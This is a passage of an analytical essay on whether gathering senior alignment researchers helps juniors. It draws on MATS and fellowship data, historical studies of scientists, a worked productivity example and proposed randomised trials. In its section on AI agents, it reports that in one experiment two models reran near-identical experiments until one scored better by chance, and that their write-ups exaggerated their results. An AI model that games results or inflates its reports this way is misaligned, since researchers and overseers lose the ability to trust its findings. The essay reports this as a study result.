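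AI assistants may also reduce the value of sitting near colleagues, because junior engineers can now ask a program many questions they would once have asked the person at the next desk. The data on comments end in December 2020, before such assistants were in common use. The data on code quality run until mid-2024, so engineers could already have used chatbots when quality improved after the three-day rule, but Emanuel and colleagues didn't measure whether they did.

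About half of the extra feedback came from follow-up conversations, in which the junior engineer often asked the questions. An assistant might replace much of this conversation and save senior staff some time. The other half came from reviewers' first comments, which can point out problems the junior engineer hadn't thought to ask about. An assistant can review code too, but its comments are less likely to reflect the team's reasons for abandoning the same approach last year.

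### Who still gains from being close

For established scientists, co-location is probably worth less than in the 1970s, and it may never have been worth much to many of them. Professors in economics and finance stopped gaining from elite colleagues, and when a star died, the output of coauthors at the same institution fell about as much as that of coauthors elsewhere. Being near juniors may lower a senior researcher's output, as it did for senior employees at the retailer. An institute that asks senior people to be present should expect them to write fewer papers.

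Nothing here shows that the internet has replaced a good supervisor nearby for students and other beginners. Even the assistant professors whom Kim and colleagues studied had already finished their training. The engineers at the retailer are closer to students in age and experience, and they lost the most when they were separated from their teams. German doctoral students also did badly after 1933. Both results make it likely that beginners still benefit from being near the people who teach them. But the German students lived long before email, and the engineers weren't doing research, so the size of the benefit for a student today is largely a guess.

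Computer networks can partly replace co-location in starting new collaborations. BITNET led to new teams of inventors, so people can find partners through a network. But it increased joint papers most between universities in the same area, and the building moves in Paris and the randomised meetings at Harvard also suggest that people often need to meet before they start working together. They may not need to stay in the same place afterwards, in which case regular visits and workshops could give established researchers much of the benefit of a shared building at a much lower cost. Visits and workshops would do less for a beginner who needs somebody to look at their work every day.

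## Would gathering senior alignment researchers raise the output of junior ones?

Gathering senior alignment researchers in one place would probably help the juniors who work there. The field as a whole would gain much less, because seniors who move leave other juniors behind. Nobody has published a study that measures either effect in alignment research, so any estimate has to rely on evidence from older fields.

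### Mentors, fellows and shared offices

In 2025 roughly 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, which includes alignment research, up from about 300 in 2022. About 500 more worked on policy and other non-technical questions, up from about 100.

Many newcomers enter alignment research through a mentoring programme. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) pairs about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and 126 received offers. Per mentor, that is about 22 applicants but only slightly more than one fellow. The four previous cohorts each attracted between 878 and 1,454 applications, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*.

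MATS fellows spend 12 weeks in Berkeley, in London or working remotely, depending on their mentor's preference. MATS gives them a stipend, housing, money for computing and a research manager. Each "stream" groups fellows and mentors around a shared research agenda, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, so the programme brings people together by topic as well as by place. Fellows who do well can apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of those who apply succeed.

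Anthropic says its Fellows Program offers close mentorship from company researchers and about $15,000 a month for computing. Constellation, which runs a shared workspace in Berkeley, handles the applications and hosts fellows who work on safety. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) runs a similar workspace. SPAR pairs junior researchers with mentors remotely and part-time, and has accepted about 300 people in a single round.

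In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that AI safety organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise juniors. If so, seniors' time is the scarce resource. Putting seniors in the same building doesn't give them more time, though it may help them use it better. A research manager can free up some of their time. In an earlier MATS cohort, the median mentor reported getting 10% more done because of a research manager.

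### What selection does to the programmes' results

The programmes' strong published outcomes may reflect whom they admit rather than what they teach, since a programme that accepts 6% of applicants should have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in the field, and that it has produced more than 215 publications in four years. Over 35% of past Anthropic fellows later joined the company full-time.

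Selection continues inside the programme. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* groups alumni by the last cohort they attended and counts those with at least one publication. Cohort numbers ending in .1 appear to denote the extension. Of the 42 alumni whose last cohort was 6.0, 26 (62%) had published, compared with 31 of the 33 (94%) whose last cohort was 6.1. The extra months with a mentor may have helped, but people in the extension had to show promise to get in and had more time to finish a paper.

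Alumni give the programme a good deal of credit. In an earlier survey, 78% said their publication would possibly or probably never have appeared without MATS. MATS also found that 10% thought it had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 8% thought it had made the paper much better. These answers are guesses about what would have happened without MATS, and the 78% figure is hard to use because it combines "possibly" with "probably".

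In a 2025 survey about how MATS had helped them, alumni mentioned research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond, but the answers are still informative about how the program helps. Résumés and references together received more mentions than skill, and both can help one junior researcher get a job at the expense of another without adding to what the field discovers.

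In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) examined 17 programmes, including MATS, SPAR, Anthropic Fellows and Constellation's Astra fellowship. None had published a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial. Only two gave the response rate for the survey their claims relied on. The closest study Thomas-Walters could find in the surrounding community compared people who had and hadn't attended effective altruism conferences, so it provides little evidence about mentoring.

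Thomas-Walters also points out that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that committed may well have entered alignment research anyway. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme aims mainly to get talented people into the field sooner, and that the funder Coefficient Giving has studied the programme's impact in detail but hasn't published the results. Getting someone started a year earlier is a real benefit, but counting the alumni who work in the field doesn't measure it.

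### How well the earlier evidence fits

No earlier study closely matches a group of alignment researchers. The table compares the main ones by the people and conditions they involve.

| Evidence | Closest case in alignment research | Main difference | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| German doctoral students after 1933 | Fellows and doctoral students | Several years of training, and a loss rather than a gain | Moderate |
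| German scientists who kept their posts | Established researchers in a shared office | Many colleagues worked on unrelated topics | Moderate |
| Coauthors of stars who died | Researchers who already work with a senior | Nearly all were established professors | Weak for trainees |
| Biology departments that hired stars | An institute that recruits a well-known senior | Most recruits came from other universities | Moderate |
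| Soviet mathematicians in America | A large influx of able newcomers | Hardly any new posts | Uncertain |
| Early biotechnology firms | Skills that few people have | No natural experiment | Weak |
| Laboratory moves in Paris | Teams that share an office building | Laboratories rather than trainees | Moderate |
| Software engineers sent home | Juniors who write code every day | Short tasks with errors that are easy to count | Good for coding, poor for choosing problems |
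| AI professors who left for industry | Students in a closely related field | Success meant founding a company | Weak |

The contrast between trainees and established researchers matters most. In the MATS cohort before the summer of 2026, 36% of applicants had reached master's level and 28% doctoral level, so fellows fall somewhere between German doctoral students and young professors. The fellowship also lasts only 12 weeks, while a German dissertation took about three years. The 1933 estimate is therefore probably too high for a summer programme, although fellows who have a mentor almost to themselves may learn faster than German students did.

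The supply of posts is harder to judge. The field grew from about 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, roughly 230 a year. Thomas-Walters cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. If the field keeps growing at the earlier rate, that is about ten fellows for every additional post. The true ratio is probably lower, because some people attend several programmes and hiring may have sped up. Even so, competition for posts could be closer to that in American mathematics in the 1990s than the field's growth suggests.

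Papers are a poor measure of output when much of the work happens in companies. Anthropic says that 25% to 50% of fellows in previous cohorts received full-time offers. A fellow who takes one and stops publishing to work on unreleased models would count as a failure if output were measured in papers. Confidentiality also limits what colleagues can teach one another. Two people from different companies may share an office but be unable to discuss their most useful results.

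A young field is likely to have more unwritten knowledge, which favours working side by side. Early genetic engineers had to learn the technique in a laboratory that already used it. But alignment researchers can often download the code for a published method and try it the same day, so the unwritten knowledge in their field is probably judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing.

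Senior researchers don't seem to agree very well on which research proposals are better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals written by a language model. Before discussion, their preferences between proposals agreed only 53% of the time, close to chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement rose to 68% for judgements they held with strong confidence.

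Baig and colleagues compared each pair's revised preferences with those of another pair, so the increase doesn't come only from two people giving in to each other. Some researchers had misread a proposal, and a conversation corrected the mistake. This is modest evidence that colleagues improve one another's judgement, though part of the increase came from leaving out less confident answers. It also suggests that a junior's gain may depend heavily on which senior is nearby.

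### Eight trainees and eight established researchers

A worked example shows how a large benefit to trainees can become a small benefit to the field. The effect on trainees comes from the German evidence, and all the other numbers are invented.

A hypothetical institute has eight trainees who each write one paper a year and eight established researchers who each write two, for a total of 24. In Germany, raising faculty quality by one standard deviation improved students' results by about 55% of the average. If a senior researcher's arrival had the same effect, the trainees would write 8 × 0.55 = 4.4 more papers a year. The established researchers would gain nothing, since the estimated effects for German scientists who kept their posts were indistinguishable from zero. The 16 people already there would therefore write 28.4 papers a year, an increase of 18%.

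The senior researcher has less time to write. Suppose she could produce five papers a year with no trainees, and each trainee takes 5% of her time, or about two hours a week. If she supervised four people in her old group and now supervises eight, she loses another 20% of her time and writes one fewer paper a year.

Her old group also loses her. If it had four trainees but was otherwise like the new one, those trainees write 4 × 0.55 = 2.2 fewer papers. The net gain is 4.4 − 1 − 2.2 = 1.2 papers, about 2.5% of the 48 that everyone involved wrote before she moved.

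Even this is generous, because one standard deviation of faculty quality is a difference between whole departments, and one person seldom changes a department's average that much. If a senior with a score of *s* joins *n* researchers who average *q*, the average rises by

(*s* − *q*)/(*n* + 1)

Suppose the eight established researchers have an average score of 2 and the standard deviation between groups is also 2. A single senior would need a score of 20, ten times the average, to raise the group's average by one standard deviation. A senior who scores 11 is still outstanding but would raise it by only (11 − 2)/9 = 1, or half a standard deviation. Two such seniors would raise it by 1.8, so it would take three to raise it by at least one standard deviation.

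| Change in papers a year | Senior raises quality by one standard deviation | Senior raises it by half |
|---|---|---|
| Eight trainees | +4.4 | +2.2 |
| Eight established researchers | 0 | 0 |
| Senior's extra mentoring | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Four trainees left behind | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| Total | +1.2 | +0.1 |

In the first column, the trainees' output rises by a factor of 1.55, so "multiply" is a fair word for the effect on them. The institute's existing members together produce 1.18 times as much as before, and the total output of everyone involved rises by a factor of 1.025. In the second column, the total barely changes.

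The result depends mostly on what the senior researcher did before. If she had no trainees, nobody loses a mentor, but she writes 2 fewer papers because she now supervises eight people. The total gain is then 2.4 papers in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Allowing established researchers to benefit too would change the totals less than one might expect, because her old colleagues would lose what her new ones gained.

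The illustration leaves out the good recruits a star tends to attract and the people she might crowd out of her research topic. Recruitment may matter less here than it did for biology departments, since MATS already turns away most of its applicants. It would matter more if the senior researcher attracted experienced people who could also become mentors.

A programme can avoid part of the loss by moving trainees instead of seniors. MATS mentors keep their jobs at companies and research organisations, and fellows come to them for 12 weeks. The German evidence also supports moving students to good professors more than it supports gathering the professors together.

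### AI agents and the value of senior judgement

AI agents could replace some of the help that juniors now get from seniors. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and their best attempt set the standard.

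The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same result. A run cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. A trainee may now get better advice on which experiment to run next from a model than from a nearby colleague, at least when the goal is clear and the results come quickly.

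Alignment problems often lack a clear goal. When Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four of the tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. The experts had seen the rule, so the comparison is unfair to the model, and with only four tasks the fall could be due to chance. A fall still makes sense, because somebody has to decide what counts as progress before anyone can optimise it.

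Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Another leading model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check. Repeating experiments is the sort of habit a junior can pick up from a careful colleague.

Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented component in any of the 540 model submissions they classified. The experts' submissions contained none either, so this result is weaker evidence of a gap between models and people than it may seem. TasteVal also doesn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving.

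In a harder test, agents also had to come up with the idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which two models each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method as good as one in a recent human paper. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

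Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups exaggerated what they had achieved. Two newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still didn't fully match it. A junior who relies on such an agent needs to know how to catch a misleading result, and may need a senior to teach them.

The models are also worse than researchers at judging alignment proposals. In Baig and colleagues' study, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' settled preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. The test had only 92 pairs of proposals, so the model's figure could be off by about 10 percentage points.

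Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion about where people still matter. Its automated researchers made progress on training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one, a problem with a score they could try to raise. Anthropic concluded that automated research on such problems is already practical, and that designing good measures of success is becoming the main bottleneck for alignment research.

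Agents therefore seem likely to change what kind of help juniors need from seniors more than whether they need help. Help with code and routine experimental design is becoming less valuable, while help with choosing problems, designing measures and questioning promising results is probably becoming more valuable. Good advice about a problem may take a senior an hour a month, on a visit or a video call. Teaching a junior to question results may take longer, because the senior has to look at the junior's experiments.

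Agents may also increase the amount of research seniors give up to mentor. If agents doubled everybody's output, the proportions in the illustration would stay the same. But if they doubled only the senior's, the senior would give up 2 papers instead of 1 for the extra mentoring, and the first column's total would fall from 1.2 to 0.2. A senior who can direct dozens of agents has a strong reason to spend less time with trainees, even though the field will later need people who can do the same job.

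### Tests that programmes could run

Programmes could learn a lot about their effect on careers from applicants they have already rejected. Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who scored just above the admission cutoff with those just below it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, a jump in later career outcomes at the cutoff is probably due to the programme. The scores already exist, and most of the outcomes are in public records, though applicants might need to consent.

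A lottery would be more convincing. In summer 2026, MATS had a waiting list of 63 people whom at least one stream had considered good enough to rank. It could have pooled them with the 63 lowest-ranked people on the offer list and drawn 63 names at random to receive offers. Mentors would still have chosen everyone in the pool, and the 63 strongest candidates would have kept their places.

This would probably reduce quality only slightly. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows in three cohorts. This suggests that small differences near the cutoff mean little, though the numbers cover only people who got in, so they don't show that applications are useless for sorting the whole pool. MATS (2026) likewise describes selection from applications as "fundamentally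 noisy".

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who succeed without and with the programme. Suppose that success means publishing within 18 months, and that 40% would manage it anyway.

| Share who publish with the programme | People needed in each group | Cohorts with 63 people in each group |
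|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95 | 2 |
| 53% | 228 | 4 |
| 50% | 385 | 7 |

The effect in the middle row is 13 percentage points, the same as that of one standard deviation of faculty quality on German students' chance of publishing in a top journal. With one cohort, a programme could reliably detect only a difference of about 25 points or more, so programmes would do better to pool their data.

Kidd objects that a programme shouldn't turn away even slightly better candidates when there may be only a few years left to make advanced AI safe. This objection is weak near the cutoff if nobody can tell who the better candidates are. A more serious problem is that a few exceptional fellows may account for most of a programme's value, and we would learn nothing about them from a lottery near the cutoff.

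A lottery for places also measures the effect of the whole programme, including the stipend, the computing budget and the credential. To isolate the effect of being near senior researchers, a programme would have to randomise proximity among the fellows it admits. It could randomly assign half the fellows to desks near senior researchers and the other half to desks on another floor. Or it could find mentors and fellows who are willing to meet either in person or remotely, and randomly decide which pairs do which, keeping the number of hours the same.

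Outside researchers could grade each fellow's final project without knowing where the fellow had sat. Detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations on these grades requires about 15.7/*d*² people in each group. For an effect of half a standard deviation, that is 63 people in each group, roughly one MATS cohort.

Fellows in the same room influence one another, so their results aren't fully independent. If rooms hold six people and the correlation between roommates' results is 0.1, the study needs 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5 times as many fellows, or about 95 in each group. The disagreement Baig and colleagues found among researchers is another reason to use a larger sample, and to have several people grade each project.

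Assigning mentors at random would be harder, because mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with. A stream with several mentors could ask each of them which fellows they would accept, then randomly assign each fellow to one of the mentors who would accept them. This would show whether some mentors consistently produce better researchers, but it would take many cohorts because most mentors take so few fellows.

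Each of these experiments should also record the seniors' output, since the evidence from engineers at the online retailer suggests that what helps juniors can reduce their seniors' output. They should measure some outcomes early, too. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models' efficiency at choosing experiments had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued, it would double six more times during an 18-month follow-up, and new fellows might then need different help from the help that earlier fellows had received from their seniors.
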